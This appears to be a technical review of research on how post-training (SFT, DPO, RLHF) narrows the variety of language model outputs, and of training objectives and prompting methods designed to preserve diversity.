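Researchers have attributed lost diversity to different training stages. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method that trains a separate reward model. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), the study found that RLHF made summaries less varied, both within one prompt and across prompts, but did not meaningfully change diversity in instruction following. "Across prompts"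 means across different requests, such as requests to summarize different texts, not rewordings of one request. A model whose summaries of unrelated texts become more alike has probably developed a uniform style.

In *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony and colleagues distinguish the variety of a model's next-token predictions from the variety of its complete outputs, and report that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. A training stage can therefore appear to reduce diversity by one measure but not the other.

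Peeperkorn and colleagues found that story diversity dropped most at DPO. They gave models 53 story ideas from an online writing forum, each with 50 different openings taken from human stories, and compared the models' stories with human ones. In five model families, the instruction-tuned version wrote less varied stories than the base version. For two generations of OLMo, they also tested the intermediate checkpoints. Diversity among stories written for the same idea fell at both SFT and DPO, and reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards had little further effect.

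The case against DPO rests mainly on measures that the researchers calculated across all the story ideas together. One of these measures is recall, the share of human stories that lie close to some generated story in embedding space, which dropped sharply at DPO. The drop seems unlikely to be the result of models writing in a style that no human in the sample used, because precision, the share of generated stories that lie close to human ones, was higher for the instruction-tuned models than for the base models. The instruction-tuned models' stories still resembled human stories but covered less of the human range.

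The 50 openings complicate the comparison with Olmo 3. Each sample came from a slightly different prompt, so some of the variety came from the human writers. A model that follows each opening closely would seem more diverse than one that steers every opening towards its most common plot, even if both gave equally varied answers to a repeated prompt.

The findings of Peeperkorn and colleagues and of Karouzos and colleagues can be reconciled by differences in SFT data. Olmo 3 Think learned from two teacher models and lost most of its diversity during SFT. Olmo 3 Instruct had broader SFT data, so more diversity remained for DPO to remove. Neither result supports the claim that one stage is generally responsible for the loss of diversity.

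### Fewer wrong answers or fewer kinds of right answer

A model that makes fewer mistakes will usually give less varied answers, because there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose a base model answers a prompt 16 times, giving the correct answer, "months", eight times and eight different wrong answers. If training makes it answer "months" every time, its answers to that prompt no longer differ in meaning, but the user has lost nothing.

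To separate this effect from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance on six tasks with checkable answers, once among all 16 answers and once among only the correct ones. They then calculated how much of the overall drop remained among the correct answers.

| Task | Share of the drop that remained among correct answers |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following explicit instructions about format) | 83% |
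| Mathematics (three sets of problems) | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | Less than 10% |

On IFEval, most of the lost variety was therefore among acceptable answers. This makes sense because an instruction to write a certain number of paragraphs, for example, leaves the content open. On the programming tasks, most of the lost variety consisted of mistakes that the trained models no longer made.

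The HumanEval figure is the least reliable because the base model solved so few of the problems. Karouzos and colleagues give the base model's success rate as 2% in one place and 18% in another. The method requires at least two correct answers to a prompt, so it can use only the few problems the base model solved more than once. Those are presumably the easiest problems and may have fewer possible solutions.

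In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) combine quality and variety in a single measure. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks, each describing only the form of the input, and sampled 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input. Two valid programs counted as different if their results differed on at least one input. The measure, "effective semantic diversity", is the number of different valid programs divided by 32.

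This score can rise while the working programs become more repetitive. If 8 of 32 programs work and all 8 are different, the score is 0.25. If training raises the number of working programs to 24, but only 12 of them are different, the score is 0.375. The user now has more options, although half of the working programs are duplicates.

Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in models based on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Preference-trained models had higher effective diversity than models trained with SFT alone, by 0.77 standard deviations for programs and 1.54 for stories. Among valid programs alone, their diversity was 1.31 standard deviations lower. The preference-trained group includes models trained by reinforcement learning as well as DPO, and the reinforcement learning models accounted for much of the gain. For the DPO models, the gain on programs was 0.39 and could have been due to chance,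 while the gain on stories was clearer, at 0.96.

The story result depends more on judgment, because no test can show whether two stories differ. GPT-4.1-mini rated both quality and similarity, and the researchers multiplied quality by dissimilarity to get a combined score. It rated the preference-trained models' stories as more alike, but so much higher in quality that the combined score rose. Better but less varied stories would suit someone who needs one good story, but might not suit an editor filling an anthology.

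For programs, Shypula and colleagues also use a pairwise formula that counts two programs as different if one works and the other crashes. Crashes can therefore raise a model's diversity score. A model whose working programs all did the same thing would score 0 if every program worked, but about 0.52 if half crashed.

DPO reduced the variety of Olmo 3 Instruct's summaries of both news articles and forum posts, but quality visibly improved only for the news articles. The embedding distance between summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles fell from 0.223 to 0.075, while the share that beat the reference summaries rose from 20% to 95%. For forum posts, the distance fell from 0.268 to 0.202, and the share that beat the references slipped from 72% to 70%.

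Variety among answers can also help when a system samples several answers and takes a majority vote. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but the final Think model, already at 93%, gained only 0.4 points because its answers were nearly all the same. On questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, voting usually lowered accuracy because the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

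### Released models

Checkpoints come from a few open models of modest size. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) set out to test the models people used. They gave 1,100 prompts with many good answers to 20 models, including now-outdated versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and sampled ten responses to each prompt from each model at a temperature of 1.

They counted two answers as different only if a person who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. The same plot with new character names would not count as different. They used this rule instead of n-grams or embeddings because standard similarity measures disagreed too often with human judgments. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier then sorted each model's ten answers into groups.

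Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 different answers out of ten, and GPT-4o averaged 2.88. Smaller models gave more varied answers, averaging 5.66 for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 6.74 for Llama 3.2 1B. Some of this extra variety was of little use. On a combined score for novelty and quality, Llama 3.2 1B scored lower than GPT-4o, although the small Gemma model scored highest.

Even the low counts may be too high. Zhang and colleagues report that the classifier agreed with human labels on 79% of test pairs, although their appendix gives 71%. If the classifier wrongly separated equivalent answers one time in five, and its errors were independent, it would sort ten equivalent answers into about two groups on average. Its error rate on very similar answers is probably lower, but a score near 2 could still mean almost no variety.

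Zhang and colleagues also tried several ways of getting more variety from three of the larger models. Rewording the prompt for each sample helped only slightly, apparently because the models favoured much the same few answers to these open questions whatever the wording. Showing the model its earlier answers and asking for a different one worked far better, and brought all three roughly level with eight human writers. The models could therefore still produce the alternatives after post-training, but these had become too improbable to appear in ten independent samples.

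Zhang and colleagues remark that current models neither represent the full diversity of human answers nor stay perfectly consistent across similar prompts. Low diversity does not guarantee consistency, since two samples from a model that splits 80/20 between two answers still disagree about a third of the time.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) make the broader claim that each model repeats itself on open-ended questions and that different models also give similar answers. One of their main examples is a request for a metaphor about time. They say the models' answers to it form just two clusters. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined these answers using several methods and found that they did not fit the two-cluster description.

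Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, but any two answers about time will have more in common than an answer about time and one about cooking. Much of the reported similarity came from this shared subject, though some remained after Schaeffer and colleagues allowed for it. They also found that changing the prompt reliably increased diversity, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. Their objection to the baseline applies less to Karouzos and colleagues, who compared each trained model with its own base model on the same prompts.

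### When less variety is a loss

Whether a narrower range of answers does harm depends on the request. Karouzos and colleagues cite *LLM output homogenization is task dependent* (Jain and colleagues, 2025) for the point that current methods can't preserve diversity only where it is useful. The same post-training affects answers to a request for the capital of France and to a request for a poem.

When a NoveltyBench prompt asked GPT-4o to roll an imaginary 20-sided die, the five published responses were 14, 17, 15, 17 and 13. A fair die would produce five results of 13 or higher only about 1% of the time, so the lack of variety is plainly a fault. When another NoveltyBench prompt asked for the best car to buy in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid all five times. Eight people named eight different cars, but each would probably give the same answer if asked again. Zhang and colleagues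 leave open whether a model should behave like one consistent adviser or like a varied group of people.

A loss of diversity matters more for questions about values, because a model with millions of users could push many of them towards one side if its answers all take that side. On PRISM, a collection of prompts that includes contested topics, the final Think model's embedding distance was 78% lower than the base model's. This drop doesn't show whether the answers take the same side, since sixteen essays can share an even-handed structure while defending different positions, or defend one position in very different language.

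The contradiction scores for PRISM suggest a difference between the two lines. Think's answers still contradicted each other slightly more often than they agreed, with a score of 1.04, while Instruct's score fell to 0.95. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether Think's answers reflected a range of views or were just incoherent. They distinguish statistical spread from the representation of different perspectives, which would need separate tests.

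The base model is also a doubtful standard for how varied a model's answers should be, because it may give too many bad answers or already favour one group's opinions. Skobelev and colleagues instead use a target population, and divide the model's collision probability by the population's. A ratio of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as the people it should represent, and a ratio below 1 means its answers are more varied than theirs.

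### What checkpoints can show about cause

Comparing checkpoints shows when diversity fell, but it is much weaker evidence of why, because each stage changes the training method, the data and the amount of training together. Karouzos and colleagues say in some places that the pattern "co-varies" with data composition and in others that the data determine it, but their evidence supports only the first claim. Their two main model lines are not independent, because Instruct inherits the effects of Think's SFT. Each line is also a single training run.

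The high diversity of RL-Zero is similarly hard to interpret. It could mean that reinforcement learning preserves variety, or that these models changed less. Their stories beat the base model's only about half the time, so there was little sign that quality had changed. A version trained for longer on programming counts against the second explanation, because its success rate on HumanEval rose from 2% to 67% and its answers were still more varied than the base model's. However, this measure of variety includes wrong answers.

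The checkpoints also do not isolate the effect of near-duplicate pairs. Olmo 3's preference data came largely from the method of Geng and colleagues, which pairs responses from a stronger and a weaker model and is not designed to keep their text similar. The drop in diversity after DPO could come from differences in style between those models, from annotators' or judges' preference for familiar text, or from the amplification of small preferences expected from the mathematics. A direct test would be to start several training runs from one SFT checkpoint, vary only the similarity of the paired responses, and sample each trained model repeatedly.

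Skobelev and colleagues used SFT to train four small instruction-tuned models on increasing amounts of human data from three large opinion surveys. Three of the four began with a median ratio between 1.6 and 2.9, above the target of 1, which means their answers were too uniform. With enough data, all four came close to 1. On human solutions to programming problems, the models started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved towards 1 from both directions.

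SFT therefore tends to give a model about as much diversity as its training data has, and doesn't inherently reduce diversity. This makes it more plausible that Think's early collapse was caused by its two teachers rather than by SFT itself. It also suggests that the first stage of Zhao and colleagues' method reduces the diversity of responses to a single prompt, because it trains on only one reference output for each input.

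Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a well-fitted model's diversity can stray. If $p$ is the target distribution, $q$ is the model's, and $C$ is the collision probability, then

$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

A divergence of 0.01 limits the gap to 0.1, which is a useful guarantee for a survey question with a one-word answer. The bound soon stops being useful for longer responses because the divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.005 per token, a 200-token response reaches a total divergence of 1, at which point the bound no longer limits the gap.

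## Trials of training objectives designed to keep diversity

The Olmo 3 checkpoints show when diversity fell, but not what would have prevented it. Several research groups have tried to preserve diversity by changing the preference pairs or the loss function, and measured both the quality and the variety of the trained model's answers.

An invented example helps to compare their methods. Suppose a model gives these four answers to the question about the grounded daughter, and other answers make up the remaining 15%:

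| Answer | Quality score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A: "The number refers to months" | 0.90 | 40% |
| B: "It means two months" | 0.85 | 10% |
| C: "The number refers to friends" | 0.20 | 30% |
| D: "Two" | 0.10 | 5% |

A common way to build pairs for DPO is to set the best answer against the worst, here A against D. B appears in no pair, so the loss does not protect it. Zhao and colleagues' method would prefer both A and B to both C and D. One of its four pairs sets A against its near-duplicate C.

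### Preferring rare good answers to common bad ones

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen et al., 2025) keeps the DPO loss and changes only how the pairs are chosen. In its method, DivPO, the model writes many answers to one prompt and a reward model scores them. A threshold, $\rho$, defines two pools. The top pool holds answers that score within $\rho$ percent of the score range from the highest score, and the bottom pool holds those equally close to the lowest. DivPO uses the most unusual answer in the top pool as the preferred answer and the most common one in the bottom pool as the dispreferred answer. How common an answer is can be measured by its probability, the frequency of its words or another model's judgment.

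In the example, the scores span 0.80. With $\rho$ at 25%, the top pool contains A and B, the bottom pool contains C and D, and DivPO uses B as the preferred response and C as the rejected one. This protects the rarer correct answer. But B and C differ in every word, so the pair doesn't isolate the mistake as A and C would. Lowering the probability of C also discourages "The number refers to", the opening C shares with A.

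Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a beta of 0.1. In the first task, the model invented a person, giving a first name, a city of birth and an occupation in a fixed format. Every correctly formatted answer earned the same reward, so most of the variety came from preferring rare valid answers to common ones. They sampled 10,000 answers from each model and divided the number of different names, cities or occupations by the number of valid answers.

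| Training | Different values, average of three fields | Valid answers | Reward model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| SFT | 17.4% | 99.6% | 0.142 |
| DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% | 0.142 |
| DivPO, by word frequency | 45.0% | 98.7% | 0.139 |
| DPO with fresh samples during training | 8.5% | 99.99% | 0.139 |
| DivPO with fresh samples during training | 54.1% | 99.8% | 0.141 |

The abstract describes the difference between the last two rows as 45.6% more diversity, but 45.6 is the gap in percentage points, and the relative increase is more than sixfold. The first row isn't quite comparable with the others because the untrained model gave fewer than half as many valid answers, and larger samples contain more repeats. Training and testing used the same single prompt, so the result doesn't show whether the variety carries over to other prompts.

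A second task does test this. The model listed five words for a story with a given title. It trained on 5,000 titles and was then tested on 1,000 new ones. With $\rho$ at 30%, DivPO's answers to a title contained 74.6% more distinct words than DPO's, and their quality score was 6.4% lower. The untrained Llama then turned each list into a one-paragraph story. The stories from DivPO's lists contained only 15% more distinct words than those from DPO's lists, and scored 0.160 for quality, compared with 0.164. Because the untrained model wrote these stories, they don't show how varied the trained model's own stories would be.

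### Variety without shorter answers

A selection rule like this can go wrong when answers vary in length. Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse, not Short*, collected five-sentence stories from two small models and found that longer stories tended to score lower on both their diversity measure (correlation with word count −0.16) and the reward model's measure of quality (−0.35). When they applied DivPO to these stories, the preferred ones were on average 50 words shorter than the rejected ones. A model trained on such pairs could easily learn to write shorter stories rather than more varied ones.

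Their own method, Diverse-NS, has the model write a story containing three given words, then redraft it under extra instructions meant to reduce repetition. The redraft becomes the preferred response and the first draft the dispreferred one, provided that the redraft:

- scores at least as high for quality as the median first draft
- scores higher for quality than its own first draft
- is more diverse than its own first draft
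- is within five words of its length

From 200,000 pairs of drafts per model, Deshpande and colleagues kept the 3,000 with the largest gain in diversity. The average difference in length was 1.35 words.

Suppose B in the example is a redraft of C, and D is a redraft of A. B passes all four tests and D fails on quality, so Diverse-NS ranks B above C, as DivPO does. Diverse-NS would reject a 50-word version of B.

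Training Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-2-7B on these pairs with DPO made their responses more diverse on four creative tasks: listing unrelated words, inventing people, finding new uses for objects and writing stories. Deshpande and colleagues describe the changes in quality as gains or minor losses. They report that a version that needs less compute, which replaces the two scores with simple statistics about the text, worked about as well. Those statistics correlated only weakly with the scores they replaced (0.20 and 0.24), so the redrafting and the length limit may matter more than the exact filter.

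### Splitting the KL penalty

Another approach leaves the pairs alone and changes how strongly the loss amplifies a preference. The KL penalty behind DPO does two jobs with one setting. It rewards the model for spreading its probability widely, and it holds the model to responses that the reference model considers likely. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give each job its own weight:

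$$J(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\alpha\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi(y)\;+\;\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

The term with $\alpha$ is the entropy, which is highest when all responses are equally likely. The term with $\beta$ is the average log probability under the reference model. If $\alpha=\beta$, the two combine into the usual penalty. The matching loss for a preference pair is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

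The method is called Soft Preference Learning (SPL). Suppose 80% of people prefer one answer to another and the reference model is evenly split. At its optimum, ordinary DPO with a $\beta$ of 0.1 gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. Raising SPL's $\alpha$ to 0.5 lowers that to 94%, and an $\alpha$ of 1 reproduces the 80/20 split.

SPL can also even out the proportions of equally good answers, which ordinary DPO at best leaves unchanged. It raises the ratio between two such answers to the power $\beta/\alpha$. If A and B have the same reward, their original ratio of 4 to 1 becomes 2 to 1 when $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$.

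In theory this works like a sampling temperature for whole responses, so SPL's optimum keeps them in the same order of probability. Ordinary temperature flattens each token's probabilities separately, which can change which response is most likely. If one opening has a probability of 70% and splits evenly between two endings, while another has 30% and only one ending, the three responses have probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%. A token temperature of 2 changes these to about 30%, 30% and 40%, making the least likely response the most likely.

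Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue. They sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and compared SPL with DPO at higher temperatures, using three measures of quality and three of diversity. SPL offered the better trade-off between quality and diversity for all nine pairs of measures. It was best for six of the nine when compared with all the sampling methods they tried, including some designed to preserve quality at high temperatures. SPL's quality still fell at high $\alpha$, but its text stayed mostly readable, whereas DPO at high temperatures produced strings of non-words.

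Another Mistral model made 128 attempts at each of a set of mathematics problems. On the hardest school arithmetic problems, SPL beat ordinary DPO by 10% and DPO with a raised temperature by 4%. Ordinary DPO was best on easy and medium problems, where a model gains little from trying a different approach.

The 80/20 calculation requires about a fifth of the dataset's labels to favour the minority's answer. If the labels are unanimous, the SPL loss keeps falling as the gap widens, just as DPO's does. Slocum and colleagues also note that raters disagreed 37% of the time in their dialogue dataset, though much of that disagreement is probably noise rather than a split worth reproducing. They got their best results with $\alpha$ between $\beta$ and 1.

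### Letting equally good answers tie

If the best answers are equally good, a trainer can also tell the model so. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, replace the Bradley–Terry model, which allows only a win or a loss, with two older models that allow a tie. In the first, by Rao and Kupper, the probabilities are

$$P(\text{win})=\sigma(d-\log 3),\qquad P(\text{tie})=8\,\sigma(d-\log 3)\,\sigma(-d-\log 3)$$

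Here $d=\beta(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)$, as in the DPO loss. With the constants used, the probability of a tie is 50% when $d$ is zero and falls to 25% when $d$ reaches 2. Training on a pair labelled as a tie therefore pushes $d$ back towards zero, which keeps the two responses in the proportions they had under the reference model. The second model, by Davidson, works similarly but pushes $d$ towards zero less strongly.

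In their translation experiments, Chen and colleagues used BLOOMZ-mt-7b, an open multilingual model, to produce 32 translations of each sentence. They treated the pair with the largest difference in quality score as a clear preference, and the non-identical pair with the smallest difference as a tie. In the example, A beats D and ties with B. They also trained Pythia-2.8B to summarize forum posts.

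Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better response in each pair marked as preferred, made translations and summaries worse. Models trained with the tie-aware losses produced output of about the same quality as models trained with DPO on clear preferences alone, and they stayed closer to the reference model.

DPO can still learn strong preferences between equally good responses when ties are left out of its training data. On new pairs of equally good translations, DPO trained only on clear preferences with a beta of 0.1 gave values of $d$ that averaged near zero but had a standard deviation of 13.2. A value of 13 means odds of more than 400,000 to 1 in favour of one translation over the other. With the Rao–Kupper loss, the standard deviation was 1.3.

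Chen and colleagues measured distance from the reference model, not the diversity of responses. A tie can't add variety, though staying closer to the reference model should preserve some.

### Several successful routes for agents

*Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) goes further and sets a target for how to divide probability among successes. It studies agents, which are models that act in several steps, such as searching an online shop and then buying something. An agent that knows only one route to its goal has no fallback if that route is blocked.

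Their method, DDO, starts from a successful run, returns to a point in the middle and asks a much larger expert model for different actions. The expert then finishes the task from each one, which shows whether that branch can succeed. Among the successful branches, the target distribution is

$$q(j)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j\mid x)^{\kappa}$$

where $x$ is the situation, $y_j$ is the action that starts branch $j$, and $\kappa$ is usually 0.5. A $\kappa$ of 1 keeps the reference proportions, and a $\kappa$ of 0 makes all successes equally likely. For each pair of successes, the loss is lowest when the model's odds match the target. For a success and a failure, it is the ordinary DPO loss.

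Treating the four answers as branches gives five pairs. In four of them, A or B beats C or D. The fifth compares A with B, with target odds of 2 to 1 instead of the original 4 to 1. SPL would reach the same ratio with $\alpha$ at twice $\beta$, but DDO sets the ratio directly from success labels and doesn't need raters to disagree.

Ko and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on two puzzle games and a simulated shop. They also adapted DivPO and the tie-aware losses to the same branches, so their study is a rare direct comparison. Coverage is the number of different successful strategies divided by the number of attempts.

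| Training | Success rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on successful runs (reference model) | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| DPO | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| DivPO, by frequency | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| DivPO, by probability | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Tie-aware DPO, Rao–Kupper | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Tie-aware DPO, Davidson | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| DDO | 0.76 | 0.40 |

Only DDO improved on the reference model's coverage. Much of this gain came from succeeding more often. Dividing coverage by the success rate gives about 0.55 different strategies per success for the reference model, 0.53 for DDO and 0.46 for DPO. DDO therefore kept nearly all the variety among successes but didn't clearly add any, while DPO lost some.

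Raising DPO's sampling temperature to 1.5 brought its coverage to 0.39, almost level with DDO, but its success rate was only 0.67. In one game, when the researchers replaced one action in a successful run, the DDO model still reached the goal 75.2% of the time, compared with 69.7% for DPO.

DivPO's weak result here is compatible with its success with names and story words, because this trial used only a few branches at each point, and they came from an expert model. The original method chose from a large pool of the model's own answers.

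### Fine-tuning towards a target

All these methods treat too little diversity as the problem, but in their September 2026 study of programming problems, Skobelev and colleagues found that a model can also be too diverse, and that ordinary SFT can correct either fault. The two models that began too diverse were from the Qwen family. Some of their variety may have been mistakes, because the comparison includes any valid Python, whether or not it solves the problem.

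Fine-tuning on too little data can reduce response diversity. One of the Qwen models began close to the human level of diversity on opinion surveys, but early in fine-tuning its collision probability on a large American survey rose to 2.22 times that of the respondents. Beyond roughly 3,000 examples, all four models were within 10% of the target on all three surveys.

Suppose 60% of people answer "yes" and 40% "no", so two people agree 52% of the time. If each of many models learns to copy one person's answer perfectly, 60% of the models always say "yes" and 40% always say "no". Averaged across models, the answers match the human split, but two answers from the same model agree 100% of the time. Skobelev and colleagues prove that this kind of variation between training runs always lowers diversity on average. A systematic bias can offset this loss, for example when training starts from a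 model that spreads its probability too widely.

The first stage of Zhao and colleagues' method resembles the single-person case because it uses one reference answer per input. For a request with many good answers, the training data would need to include several of them.

### Familiar text and a change of prompt

Human preferences may themselves be a source of narrowing. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that annotators favour familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. To test this, they took 6,874 pairs of responses that people had rated equally correct and compared their helpfulness ratings with their log probabilities under a base model. More probable text got higher ratings. They model the reward as

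$$r(y)=r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)+a\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

and estimate $a$ at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with an uncertainty of 0.07. Under this reward, the ideal trained model raises the reference probabilities of equally good answers to the power $1+a/\beta$, so common answers gain on rare ones.

This is good evidence that the bias exists, but its strength is uncertain. Equally correct responses can differ in clarity, and clearer text may be more predictable. The estimate also uses log probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log probability of the whole response. With $a$ = 0.57 and beta = 0.1, the power would be 6.7. If the bonus applies per token instead, the power for two 100-token responses would be only about 1.06.

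Replacing human annotators with models may not remove the bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that model judges that seem to prefer their own writing actually prefer predictable text, whoever wrote it. The paper itself finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes what the model prefers as a judge.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each, instead of a single joke. The most likely single joke may always be the same, but a list that repeated it five times would be very unlikely. The table gives average diversity in meaning across several models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. A score of 100 would mean completely unrelated answers.

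| Prompt | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Quality scores for poems were similar with and without probabilities. Between 59% and 89% of the gain came from asking for a list. At least for stories, people saw a larger benefit from the probabilities than that suggests. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the diversity of stories at 2.74 for single answers, 2.76 for lists and 3.06 for lists with probabilities. But *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found little or no benefit from the probabilities. On simple questions with many possible answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the answers when asked for a plain list of up to 100 and 87.2% when asked for probabilities too. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

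Zhang, Yu and colleagues report that their prompts recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. This seems to conflict with the conclusion of Karouzos and colleagues that the loss lies in the model's weights. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from earlier work, in which 40% to 79% of questions about common misconceptions drew answers with only one meaning after preference training. (On factual questions, of course, a single meaning may simply be the right answer.)

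The two findings are compatible because the same weights give different probabilities for different prompts. As in NoveltyBench, the alternatives survive training but rarely appear when a user asks for a single answer. Karouzos and colleagues always asked for one answer at a time, so they didn't test whether other prompts would bring out the alternatives. Prompting therefore avoids the narrowing but doesn't reverse the change that training made to the model.

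### Near-duplicates from reworded prompts

None of these trials used near-duplicate pairs built from answers to reworded prompts, and none measured how much answers agreed across rewordings. Lanchantin and colleagues drew each pair's candidates from one prompt, and Ko and colleagues drew theirs from one situation. Chen and colleagues used tied translations of the same sentence that were close in quality, but didn't select them for similar wording. Deshpande and colleagues did change the prompt to get their redrafts, but they changed it to request a different kind of story.

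Some of the methods could also lower measured consistency, because more varied answers to a prompt agree less often even when rewording the prompt has no effect.

DDO looks the easiest to adapt, since the answers to ten wordings could replace the branches. "The number refers to months" and "It means two months" would both count as successes, with a target ratio between them, and both would be preferred to "The number refers to friends". But the comparison between "months" and "friends" would still use the ordinary DPO loss, which can fall while both answers become less probable. The target would not prevent this drop in probability, because it fixes only the ratio between the correct answers.
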